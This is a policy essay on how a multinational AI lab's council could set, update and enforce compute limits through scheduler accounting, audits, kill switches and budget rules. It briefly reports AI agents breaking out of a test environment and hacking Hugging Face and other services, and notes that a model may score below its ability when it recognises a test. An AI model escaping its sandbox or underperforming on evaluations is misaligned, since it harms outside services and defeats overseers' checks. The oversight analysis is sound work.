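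Since 2024, a compute limit has become more likely to miss a highly capable model. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They also thought that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to advance a model by several generations. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. If so, a council whose limit fell between the two models' compute totals would have voted on GPT-4.5 but not on GPT-5.

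Distillation has a similar effect, since a small model can gain much of a large one's capability with a fraction of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review of ways to monitor AI chips, lists distillation among the methods that could keep capable models below regulatory thresholds. The review also warns that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. A joint lab can partly address this by counting reinforcement learning and the teacher model's compute towards the run limit.

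Even if a training threshold counts more kinds of training, it still misses computation at the time of use. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer, or tries many answers and picks the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much computation per task is worth about five times as much pre-training. Giving a model 10,000 times the usual computation per task would then be worth about 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or roughly 600, times as much pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27, so it could fall below both the European and Californian thresholds and still match models above them.

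Ord acknowledges that the gain is uneven. Extra computation helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. Many methods reach a plateau after which more computation adds little, although developers were quickly raising that plateau when Ord wrote. Using more computation per task also limits how much a model can do at once, because a user with the usual chips who puts 100 times as much computation into every task can do only 1% as many tasks.

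Ord thinks regulators would struggle to include this computation in a threshold, because the rule would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A council is better placed to do so because it already votes on the lab's inference envelope, and management can record how much computation each internal task uses. The council could require management to test a model with the most computation staff intend to use, and to ask the council again before going far beyond that level. This wouldn't control outsiders who ran a released model on their own chips, so the council would have to consider such use before agreeing to publish the weights.

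### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Algorithmic progress weakens even a well-chosen limit, because better methods produce the same abilities with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability, measured by how well language models predict text, falls by a factor of three each year. Estimates based on test scores tend to be higher, some at a factor of about 6 a year, because they also include improvements in data and in training after pre-training. Estimates of catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a level that an earlier model has already reached, range from a factor of 16 to a factor of 60 a year.

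If methods improve threefold each year, the gains compound, and two years from now a run of 10^26 FLOP will match one of 9 × 10^26 FLOP today. At sixteenfold a year, the two-year gain is 256 times. The table shows how each rate would affect a fixed council limit of 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly improvement | What the limit permits after two years, compared with today | Limit that would permit only today's level after two years | Time until the limit is ten times too high |
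|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 times | 36 times as much | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 months |
| 16 times | 256 times as much | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 months |
| 60 times | 3,600 times as much | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 7 months |

The last two rows measure catch-up progress, which is how little compute a developer needs to repeat something that others have already done, often by learning from their models. They don't show that the lab could use 10^26 FLOP to build what would take 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP today, since nobody knows what a run of the larger size would produce. These rows are most relevant to a limit meant to keep a known dangerous ability out of the lab. The lower rates are probably a better guide for a limit meant to slow work at the frontier.

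An average can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If the lab's own researchers made a similar discovery, the limit could be badly out of date before its next review.

Scher and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on training can last only if states also restrict research into better algorithms. Under their proposed treaty, larger runs could use only methods on an approved list. Most joint labs can't adopt that restriction because they exist partly to find better methods, so their limits will have to change over time.

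Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower a threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But regulators can raise it if experience shows that models of a certain size are harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself. They may also want to raise it to spare the growing number of small companies that can afford a large run as chips get cheaper. This last reason doesn't apply to a joint lab, where the rule covers one well-funded organisation, so the case for lowering the threshold is stronger there than in general regulation.

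Lowering the limit that triggers a vote takes up more of the council's time. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the hypothetical lab's capabilities envelope covers at most seven runs that size. If the council lowered the limit for two years to match a threefold annual rate of progress, it would fall to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same envelope could cover 65 runs that size. Delegates can't examine dozens of safety cases a year, and they would soon approve them without reading them. The council would then do better to approve a series of similar runs together, or to rely more on tests of what the models can do.

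### Keeping the limit current

The simplest remedy is to give the limit an expiry date. A year seems about right, since at the middle rates in the table a limit is ten times too high after 10 to 15 months. The resolution must also specify what happens if the council can't agree on a replacement. If the limit disappeared, management and any state that wanted faster progress would gain from a deadlock. It would be safer for a lower limit, say a third of the old one, to take effect automatically until the council votes for something else.

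A scheduled revision could use the lab's own measurements. Each year, the expert advisers would choose an older model and have staff measure how much compute current methods need to match its test scores. If the original training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the new version takes 2 × 10^24, methods have improved fourfold, and a limit of 10^25 would fall to 2.5 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using this measure, called effective compute, because outsiders lack the access and skill to measure it, but they think it suits internal use at a developer. The council's advisers could have that access. They would have to choose the tests themselves, since management could make progress look slower by picking tests on which the new methods help little.

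Another risk of setting the threshold by an automatic formula is that it would rise whenever companies trained larger models. Hooker suggests using a percentile of the models released each year, and Heim and Koessler discuss a threshold ten times below the largest model in the world. Either rule would keep attention on the biggest models, but a joint lab could start ever larger runs without a vote because its competitors had become less cautious, even as each FLOP produced more capability than before.

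The council can catch dangerous models below the compute limit by adding capability tests. If any of the lab's models, whatever its size, reached a set score on tests of hacking, biological weapons or the ability to do AI research, management would need a vote before training a successor. However, it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and a model may score below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested. The number of FLOP used in training doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it is worth keeping as a separate trigger even after the tests improve.

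Some discoveries require changing the thresholds before the yearly review. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change them immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing states approve it. A joint lab could give its expert advisers the same power, but only to lower the threshold, because a proposal to raise it can wait for the council's next meeting.

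## How an approved compute limit would be enforced

On a shared supercomputer, a program called the job scheduler can stop work that exceeds an approved limit. Researchers submit jobs to the scheduler instead of starting work on the chips directly. Each job specifies the number of chips, the maximum running time and the account whose allocation it will use, and the scheduler starts it, keeps it waiting or rejects it. Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, already has most of the controls a council would need.

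### From the vote to the machine

Suppose the council of the invented lab approves 50 million GPU-hours for capabilities research, 20 million for safety research and 10 million for inference. The vote could reach the chips in four steps:

1. The council's secretariat enters the three amounts in an allocation ledger, the official record of how much each programme may use. Every entry, including any later transfer, cites the vote that authorised it.
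2. The operator of the machines creates one scheduler account for each programme and loads its balance. Slurm counts in minutes, so the capabilities account gets a limit of 3 billion GPU-minutes.
3. Management opens sub-accounts for individual projects and training runs. Anything a sub-account uses also counts against the programme's balance.
4. Every job names its account, and the scheduler checks the balance before starting it.

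Slurm enforces these limits only if an administrator turns enforcement on, according to *Resource Limits*, the documentation from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. In the basic mode, a job can start when the account is nearly empty, and Slurm kills it when the balance runs out. In "safe" mode, Slurm starts a job only if the balance covers it to the end, and lets it finish even if someone lowers the limit while it is running. Safe mode suits training runs, because killing one wastes all the work since the last saved copy of the weights. But a council that lowered the compute limit mid-year would also have to order running jobs to stop.

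Slurm can also let old usage fade from the count, which helps to share a machine fairly from week to week but would prevent it from enforcing a yearly limit. With a half-life of one week, the counter settles at about ten times the daily usage. Even if the capabilities programme used every chip in the invented lab, about 220,000 GPU-hours a day, its counter would level off at 2.2 million, far below the limit of 50 million. The operator would have to turn the fading off, and the council's advisers could check that the limit works by submitting a job to an account with no GPU-hours left.

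The number of hours a job takes can also differ from the number its account pays for. NERSC's *Resource Usage Policies*, from a US government supercomputing centre in California, give this formula:

Charge = hours × number of nodes × priority factor × machine factor

A joint lab could use the machine factor to convert all usage to reference-chip hours, with a factor of 1 for an H100 and 2.3 for a B200. But NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* also lists a 50% discount for ordinary GPU jobs that use at least 128 nodes. With that discount, large training runs could take all 80 million of the invented lab's GPU-hours and count as only 40 million against the capabilities envelope. Slurm also allows a factor of zero, so that a job adds nothing to the count. The resolution therefore has to set the charging factors as well as the envelopes.

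A job can also tie up chips that it doesn't reserve. If it takes one of the eight chips in a node but all of the node's memory, nobody else can use the other seven. Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputer that serves EuroHPC projects, discourages this by setting a second limit on the use of memory and ordinary processors. In an example from Discoverer's *SLURM GPU billing*, a project that always took all the memory would reach this limit after using only about 640 of its 5,000 GPU-hours.

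### When the balance runs out

Once a project on Discoverer has used its GPU-hours, it can't run any more GPU jobs until the centre extends or renews its allocation.

Many other centres let projects exceed their compute allocations. Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) does so because most of the machine's costs are fixed and unused time is wasted, according to its *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use*. NSC caps the excess mainly because long, low-priority jobs that start on a quiet Sunday can block more important work during the week. In the United States, Argonne National Laboratory's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* (ALCF) and Jefferson Lab's *Allocations & fair share* also let projects continue past their allocations. The table applies each rule to a capabilities envelope of 50 million GPU-hours.

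| Centre | What happens when a project has used its allocation | Most that the capabilities programme could use |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | No more GPU jobs | 50 million |
| NSC | The project can run up to 1.5 times its allocation | 75 million |
| ALCF | For 11 months, very large jobs keep normal priority up to 125% of the allocation; other jobs get low priority | 62.5 million, plus idle time |
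| NERSC | Only the lowest-priority queue remains open, free of charge | 50 million, plus idle time |
| Jefferson Lab | The project's priority falls drastically | 50 million, plus idle time |

ALCF's rule is the worst fit for a council that wants to limit capabilities research, because it favours jobs that use at least a fifth of the machine. A joint lab could stop capabilities research when it reaches its compute limit and let the safety programme use idle chips without counting that use against its allocation, since the council has no reason to cap safety work.

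The council also needs a rule for hours that a programme doesn't use. LUMI's *Resource cut-off policy* (2026) cuts a project to 60% of its allocation after six months unless it has used more than 40% by then. Under this rule, a safety team that had used 7 million of its 20 million hours by the end of June would lose 8 million. The rule discourages hoarding, but in a joint lab it would reward management for keeping the safety team short of staff if management could then give the lost hours to the capabilities programme. The recovered hours should therefore go into a reserve that only the council can allot.

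### Reports, audits and sanctions

NERSC finalises its accounts once a day, so a project can overrun by up to a day's usage before the centre restricts it. In the invented lab, an overrun of that size would be less than 0.5% of the capabilities envelope. A monthly report would be enough for the council, and could list the hours each programme used, any job charged at an unusual rate, every transfer, and every run above 10^23 FLOP.

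Auditors would then compare records kept by different people: the scheduler's logs, the data centre's electricity readings, and the research team's notes and results. If the logs list half the chips as idle while the building draws nearly full power, someone is running work outside the scheduler or the logs are wrong.

Accounting software can reject a purchase order when a budget line is empty, much as a scheduler can block a job. But this financial control ends once the lab has paid for the chips, because moving them from a safety experiment to a capabilities run produces no invoice. The scheduler does record each job's account, user, number of chips and running time. However, the user enters the account name and may enter the wrong one, so an auditor has to look at the work itself to check.

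Public computing centres already punish users who break the rules. OLCF's *Project Reporting Policy*, an archived policy from the early 2010s, set penalties for late reports from projects using the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. If a quarterly report was a month late, the centre suspended the project's new jobs, and after three months it suspended the logins of everyone on the project.

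These penalties would need some changes in a joint lab. Suspending the safety team because management filed a report late would punish the wrong people, and closing the whole lab would punish the states that paid for it. If a programme exceeds its envelope, the council could deduct the excess, or perhaps twice the excess, from the programme's next one. Deliberate mislabelling is management's responsibility, so the managers should lose some of their authority to start runs or, in a serious case, the director should lose their job.

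### Who holds the switch

In August 2026, OpenAI showed that a developer can stop selected kinds of work while the rest continues. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July the company's AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. There was also early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might have critical hacking abilities.

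On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Staff had decided workload by workload what could safely resume and gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but the company was still holding back some smaller experiments at the start of September.

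A council enforcing a run limit would need to stop work just as selectively. But OpenAI itself chose which runs to stop and when to resume them, and the public account of what stopped comes from the company. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay to Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pause is good evidence that the technical means to stop selected runs exist, but it doesn't show that outsiders could use them against a management that wanted to continue.

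If a joint lab's management administers the scheduler, the member states are not much better off than those outsiders. Changes to Slurm's limits take effect immediately, so an administrator could raise a balance on Friday evening, run a large job over the weekend and restore the old figure on Monday. The changes should appear in the logs, but these are kept by the same people.

The simplest remedy is to have a separate organisation run the machines. On LUMI, each funder's allocator works independently of the others and of the central support team, according to course notes from LUMI (2024). The support team can't give a user extra storage out of a funder's share, because that share isn't LUMI's to allocate. LUMI also calculates charges on a separate computer system from its scheduler, Slurm, partly because Slurm can't handle the formulas. A joint lab could put its charging system under the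 council's secretariat and send every member state a copy of the raw logs as jobs finish, so that nobody could later change them unnoticed.

EFAI might get this separation without planning for it if its hours are on public supercomputers that national centres already operate. But an outside operator may be slow to make urgent changes for engineers. An operator with only one large customer may also come to side with that customer.

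Some limits don't depend on an administrator, such as the physical limits on connections between chips that Sastry and colleagues discuss. If a lab links its chips in small groups, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them, a training run that needs several groups becomes impractically slow. Changing the cables takes workers and time, and an inspector can see the result. But this cabling would also obstruct a large run that the council had approved, so it suits only the part of the lab reserved for smaller work.

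### The advantage of the host state

Member states could also spread the data centres across their territories, so that no single government controls all the chips. The EU's gigafactory tender allows a project to use sites in one country or several, and EuroHPC and the participating states will jointly buy computing time from it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Hosting a data centre gives a state a faster way to enforce the limit than going to court over a contract for computing time, because the state can cut off the building's electricity the same day.

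Forethought would put half of its international project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres, to guard against the United States taking full control of the centres after the project has created AGI.

The division still favours the United States. Suppose the invented lab has 5,000 of its 10,000 chips in the United States and 625 in each of the other eight founding states. The United States could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP alone in 58 days, while any other founder would need about 15 months. If the other eight withdrew their chips in protest, they would only double the length of the run. If the United States withdrew its half, the others would have to coordinate eight sites to do the same work.

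A kill switch could correct this imbalance only if it works when the host government doesn't want it to. The host controls the police, the power supply and physical access to the building, and its courts have authority over the staff. The host could disconnect a remote switch before breaking the agreement, or repair the machines after someone used the switch. Destroying the chips would be harder to reverse, but no government would want to do that in an ordinary dispute over the budget.

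Forethought doesn't specify whether one leader could use the kill switch alone. If one could, any of nine governments could stop the project at any time, including for reasons unrelated to safety. If several had to agree, a host that moved quickly might finish before they did. In either case, the switch can't enforce the division of compute between programmes, because it stops all work and can't move an hour of compute from capabilities research to safety research.

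As a second safeguard, Forethought suggests encrypting the model's weights and giving each founder a part of them, if technically feasible. Decrypting them would take six of the nine founders (two thirds). This would protect a stored model even if the host seized the building, but it would do less for a model in training, because its weights are normally readable on the chips while the chips are running.

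Europe has a smaller version of the same problem. EuroHPC and six countries are paying for LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer that will be in Finland (Stanciuc, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, 2026). Finland has no obvious reason to seize it, and if it did, the other funders could refuse to pay for the next machine. That threat is weaker if a lab is close to building something that would make the next machine unnecessary. A hosting agreement should therefore at least prevent the host from controlling the scheduler and the ledger, so that the other states would find out quickly if it took more than its share.

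### What an inspector can verify

To use any of these switches well, the council needs to know what the chips are doing. Some of the questions are much easier to answer than others:

| Question | Main evidence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does the lab have? | Serial numbers and a physical count | High |
| How long did each programme hold them? | Scheduler logs and electricity readings | High, if management doesn't control the logs |
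| Were they training a model or using one? | Network traffic and saved weights | Fair, but poor for reinforcement learning |
| Do several jobs belong to one training run? | Saved weights and re-run samples | Fair, with full access |
| Was it safety or capabilities research? | Expert review of the work | Low, because much work serves both purposes |

In ordinary training of a large model, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange updates. When the same chips answer users' questions, which is called inference, they can run many separate copies of the model that hardly communicate. Network traffic can often reveal the difference without anyone reading the data. Training by reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it consists largely of inference.

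Most research on verification has focused on how a government can check a company or a rival state that wants to keep its work secret, which is a harder problem than a council faces. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training. The developer keeps a record of the training, and an inspector re-runs small parts of the training to check that the record leads to those weights. Belfield describes another use of Shavit's work, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation.

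*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for cloud companies. These companies already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so they could keep records for regulators, verify some of what customers do and cut off those who break the rules.

Later work depends less on any single method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Several of these need more research before states could rely on them.

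Scher and colleagues would start by checking whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. They think inspectors will need continuous physical access to the chips at first, because remote checks are at an early stage and an owner could avoid some of them by not updating a chip's software. They would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a treaty on this model would have to cover very small data centres. They rely partly on interviews with researchers to check compliance with restrictions on research methods.

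A joint lab's council can write full access for its auditors into the lab's statutes. The auditors could then read the code, question the researchers and repeat part of a training run on the lab's own machines. If members don't trust one another's auditors with the lab's results, methods that check compute use without revealing those results become useful.

Close monitoring also uses compute. OpenAI's new system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

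If 25 million of the capabilities programme's hours went to inference during reinforcement learning, monitoring would take another 5 million. Management might want to count those 5 million hours against the safety research grant, which would use up a quarter of it. The ledger should record them under the capabilities programme, because that programme's work makes the monitoring necessary.

### Gaps in the count

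The scheduler can count only the jobs that go through it. Management could use the cash budget to rent chips from a cloud company, and at the October transaction price, $10 million would buy 3.6 million H100-hours. The council can track most of this outside compute by requiring a ledger entry before the finance office pays for any of it. The supplier would send its usage records directly to the secretariat, and the hours would count against the programme that used them. Free chip time from sponsors and partner institutes needs an entry too, but it produces no invoice, so the auditors would have to ask where each important model came from and compare its size with the recorded hours.

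Some users of public supercomputers have already mislabelled their work. LUMI found that people were running production work in a queue meant for software development because the wait there was shorter. It halved the queue's maximum run time from six hours to three, which made long production runs less convenient, and doubled the largest job allowed from 16 to 32 nodes because developers needed more. A single job could still use at most 96 node-hours. NERSC bans production work in its equivalent queue and can suspend the accounts of users who break the rule.

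Random checks would separate safety from capabilities research better than time limits, since both kinds of research may need long jobs. Suppose that 2 million of the 20 million hours charged to safety research went to other work. If auditors picked 30 hours at random from the 20 million and examined the job running in each, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong label. Sampling hours rather than jobs matters because a few large jobs may use most of the compute. The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise a wrong label when they see one. They would do this far more reliably for a commercial training job than for a safety project chosen for its usefulness to the next model.

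Managers could also declare one large run as several smaller ones. Slurm's cap on the GPU-minutes of a single job wouldn't stop them, because even an honestly declared training run commonly consists of many jobs. So the ledger should give each training run its own sub-account and record which saved weights every job starts from. If a manager declared three runs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP that continued from one another, the ledger would add them up to 1.5 × 10^25 and block the third until the council had voted. Shavit's method of re-running samples of the training could test whether the recorded sequence is genuine.

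All these checks work best when management wants to avoid being caught. Scher and colleagues note that methods for detecting hidden violations don't prevent open ones. If a director refused to follow the ledger, the council would need the operator, or the state where the chips are located, to stop the jobs.

### If the council fails to vote

When the budget year ends, the scheduler will follow its settings whether or not the council has agreed on a new budget. If Slurm is set to reset its usage counters yearly, every programme will get last year's full allocation again on 1 January without a vote. Without a reset, a programme that has used all its hours won't be able to start another job. The founding agreement should specify which happens so that the decision isn't left to a system administrator.

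If member states don't approve a new budget, letting last year's allocation continue keeps the lab open but favours the states that liked the old budget. They could block every proposal to give safety research more compute and lose nothing. If all work stopped instead, any group large enough to block the budget could threaten to close the lab. A shutdown would interrupt safety research as well as capabilities research, and the chips would lose value in the meantime.

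A joint lab could adapt a rule from the EU's own budget. If the EU starts a year without a budget, it can generally spend up to one twelfth of the previous year's amounts each month. In the invented lab, this would give capabilities research 4.2 million GPU-hours a month, safety research 1.7 million and inference 0.8 million. The monthly capabilities hours would be enough for a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so most experiments could continue.

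Management could still save several months' hours for a larger run. The run limit therefore has to stay in place under the monthly rule, and no new run could exceed it until the council votes. Any chips the lab installed during the deadlock would stay in reserve.

A large run that the council has approved needs different treatment, because it may take six months and continue past the end of the year. The original approval should reserve compute hours for the whole run, so that a dispute over the next budget doesn't end a project that the states have already examined. The planned pauses for testing would still apply, and bad results could still stop the run.

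If the deadlock lasted more than six months, the capabilities allowance could shrink by a tenth each month while the safety allowance stayed the same. This would give states that wanted faster progress a reason to compromise, but it would also give states that wanted a slowdown a reason to wait. How often deadlocks occur depends on the voting rule. They would be unlikely under Forethought's draft treaty, which lets the United States pass a budget alone, but a lab that required a supermajority for its budget would probably face one eventually.

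## What money still controls, and budgets that use both

A joint lab would need a money budget even if its council voted on every GPU-hour, because it would still have to pay its researchers, the auditors who check the ledger and the guards who protect the chips. The council therefore has to decide whether voting on compute as well as money would bring enough benefit to justify the extra work.

### The case for money

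Governments generally need their parliaments' approval to commit public funds, and parliaments approve sums of money. National audit offices know how to check invoices and payrolls but have little practice checking machine time. Juijn and colleagues list "competitive compute" among the things a CERN for AI must have, yet they ask for it as a sum of money, which a finance ministry can act on. Promising computing time instead doesn't remove the need for money, because someone has to buy the machine first.

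Two successive votes can meet this objection. Parliaments first approve the money as usual, and the council then divides the chips bought with it. The auditors keep their ordinary accounts and also have to check a second set for the chips, which adds only modest work if the scheduler already keeps the records.

Treasuries also like budgeting in money because they can reconsider the amount every year. Antena 3 quotes a letter in which the Dutch government said it would rather expand AI infrastructure flexibly than commit to a large advance reservation at future gigafactories. A yearly vote on compute gives states some of this freedom. But a lab planning a six-month training run needs firm promises of capacity, and a treasury that dislikes long commitments will dislike them whether they are made in money or compute.

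A lab also needs money to hire staff, license data, secure its buildings and repair its cooling, and a vote on GPU-hours covers none of this. A budget in money lets management choose the cheapest mix of people and machines. Suppose a programme has 50 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation, and ten engineers at $400,000 each could raise that to 36%. The programme would gain as much computation as it would from another 10 million hours. The engineers would cost $4 million, while the hours would cost $27 million at the October transaction price. If the council has voted a generous compute line and a tight staff line, management can't choose to hire the engineers instead.

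The council could let a programme trade some of its compute hours for staff money at a published price. A safety team short of researchers would gain most from this. The lab would recover the money by renting out the returned hours, and Petropoulos and colleagues already count compute rental among their proposed lab's revenues.

Fixed compute allocations can leave chips idle. If the safety programme has 30 million chip-hours and can use only 24 million, the other 6 million would rent for about $16 million. Under a money budget, management would give the chips to whoever had work for them. Universities could use some of the spare time for jobs that the lab can interrupt at short notice. Some waste will remain, and a council that wants to limit capabilities research has to accept it.

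Another objection is that voting on compute draws ministers into scientific detail. They might argue over whether an interpretability project deserves 2 million hours or 3 million. The council can avoid most of this by voting on a few large programmes and leaving projects to management. But someone still has to decide what counts as safety research, and a delegate who dislikes the decision will want to reopen it.

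States that own data centres would also have an advantage if the lab counted contributions in GPU-hours. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, suggests placing the lab's 200,000 superchips on at most five campuses, so most of the EU's 27 members would have none. A state without a suitable machine can still pay for time on someone else's, as several of LUMI-AI's funders do in Finland. The Brussels Times lists 18 EU members that have agreed to buy time at the gigafactories jointly with EuroHPC, but Luxembourg and the Netherlands, both founders of EFAI, are not among them. The simplest protection is to base voting rights on population or on the money value of each contribution, so that supplying the hours brings no extra votes, although the host would still control the police and the power supply.

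### When a limit works better than a price

*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, compares two ways for a central authority to control an activity. To reduce pollution, for example, it can limit what a factory emits, or charge the factory for each tonne and let the owner decide how much to emit. If the authority knew all the costs and benefits, it could get the same result either way, because every limit has a matching charge.

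The two methods differ when the authority doesn't know how much it will cost the factory to cut its emissions. A limit fixes the emissions and leaves the cost uncertain. A charge fixes the cost of the last tonne and leaves the emissions uncertain. Weitzman's main result says which mistake is worse:

Advantage of a charge over a limit = σ² × (c − h) ÷ (2c²)

Here h is how steeply the harm from one more unit rises as the total grows, c is how steeply the cost of giving up one more unit rises as the cuts get deeper, and σ² measures the authority's uncertainty about that cost. The formula is exact when both curves are straight lines and approximate otherwise. A limit does better when h is larger than c, which makes the result negative, and a charge does better when c is larger.

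For compute, suppose a council believes that 50 million GPU-hours is the right amount for capabilities research, because at that point one more hour adds $3 to the value of the research and does $3 of harm. (Nobody can really put a dollar figure on this harm, but the example has to use one.) The council can limit the programme to 50 million hours or charge it $3 an hour. Then every hour turns out to be worth $1 more to the research than the council expected.

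| | Harm rises steeply | Value falls steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of one more hour, for each extra million hours used | Rises by $0.10 | Rises by $0.02 |
| Value of one more hour, for each extra million hours used | Falls by $0.02 | Falls by $0.10 |
| Best total in hindsight | 58 million hours | 58 million hours |
| Use under the limit | 50 million hours | 50 million hours |
| Loss from the limit | $4 million | $4 million |
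| Use under the charge | 100 million hours | 60 million hours |
| Loss from the charge | $104 million | $0.2 million |

Under the charge, the programme keeps adding hours until one more is worth only $3. If the value falls slowly, it adds another 50 million hours, the last of which does $8 of harm. Wrongly choosing a charge over a limit costs the council $100 million, while the opposite mistake costs only about $4 million. Weitzman noticed the same imbalance and expected that planners unsure of both curves would often prefer limits, which are better at preventing very bad mistakes.

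### What would have to be true of training compute

Weitzman's argument favours a compute limit only if the harm from extra compute rises steeply near the limit. That is plausible for the size of a single run, since some dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow. It is much less clear for a programme's total hours, because in Gan's model each additional hour of research compute speeds up progress by less than the one before. The argument therefore supports a run limit better than a capabilities envelope.

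The value of extra compute also has to fall slowly, and there is reasonably good evidence that it does. For years, leading developers have wanted more chips than they could get, which suggests that they were far from the point where another hour of compute would be worthless.

A footnote in Weitzman's paper may contain the best argument for limiting compute. His main formula assumes that surprises about cost and surprises about harm are unrelated. If a unit turns out to be more expensive to give up when it also does more harm, limits gain an extra advantage. AI research probably works this way. A new method that makes every GPU-hour more productive raises the value of the hour, and it may also bring dangerous abilities closer. Under a charge, the programme would respond by using more compute when each hour may do more harm. If the harm in the right-hand column of the table had also turned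 out $1 an hour higher, fifty million hours would still have been the right amount. The limit would then have cost nothing and the charge $6 million, although the charge did better in that column before.

The case for reserving hours for safety research depends on how easily the lab can buy more. Weitzman points out that when an organisation can buy any amount of a good outside at a fixed price, a shortage costs it only that price. In his contrasting example, a factory runs out of specialised ball bearings, the workers and machines that need them stand idle, and the loss is far greater than the bearings' value. When H100s are easy to rent, a safety team that is 5 million hours short needs only $14 million, so a money line would serve it well. When suppliers have sold their capacity a year ahead, the money is of little use and the researchers have to wait.

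Weitzman also considers production with fixed capacity, where output is about the same under limits or charges, so he thinks other considerations should decide between them. A lab that owns its chips and can't rent more has a fixed total of chip hours. But management can still move the chips between programmes in an afternoon, so the council gains more from voting on how to divide the hours than on how many there are.

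Fisheries are a counterexample. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) describe Weitzman's later finding that a tax on catches works better than quotas when nobody knows how many young fish will join the stock. Fish are harder to catch when they are scarce, so boats that pay the tax stop earlier in a bad year, while a quota stays the same. This argument for charges probably doesn't carry over to compute, because a training run that is about to produce a dangerous model costs no more per hour than a harmless one.

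### Why a cash budget is not a price

None of this supports cash budgets, because a cash budget is a limit set in dollars, not a price in Weitzman's sense. His price is a charge on each unit, paid by producers who keep whatever they save, whereas the managers of a public lab receive a fixed sum and normally spend all of it. The number of GPU-hours that sum buys changes with the rental market, so the council gets neither the certainty of a compute limit nor the flexibility of a per-unit charge.

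A true price would be a fee that the capabilities programme paid for each hour of compute, perhaps into a fund for safety research. The council would have to ensure that the programme could keep what it saved and that nobody increased its grant to cover the fee. Otherwise, management would have little reason to use less compute. Charges also work best with many independent producers, because those that can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting, but a joint lab has only a few programmes under one director.

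Weitzman found it striking that private companies almost never use internal prices to distribute their own resources. Ford and General Motors had tried internal prices on a small scale and gone back to ordinary planning. This supports allocating chips directly, but managers made the allocations in those companies, and a council of member states is more like a meeting of shareholders. The council's members may also disagree about how harmful extra compute is, whereas the planning authority in Weitzman's model has a single view.

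He did think a mixture could be best. In his example, one authority sets a quota for fish from a large lake and a price for fish from a small pond, because costs behave differently in the two places. By the same reasoning, a lab could limit large training runs in FLOP and control staffing with a cash budget.

### Soldiers and fishing boats

The US Congress votes on both the number of people in the armed forces and the money for them. The U.S. Code's *Personnel strengths* section requires it to authorise each year how many active-duty personnel each service may have on the last day of the fiscal year. Congress may not appropriate money for those personnel until it has authorised their number. The authorised total for 2026 was 1,302,800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a briefing on the annual defence bill. The administration asked for 1,342,900 for 2027,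 and by August the House and a Senate committee had both adopted that figure.

A joint lab could copy the order of these votes, so that its finance office released no money to the capabilities programme until the council had approved the programme's compute hours. Without such a rule, management might still have its full cash budget during a dispute over compute, and could spend it on renting chips.

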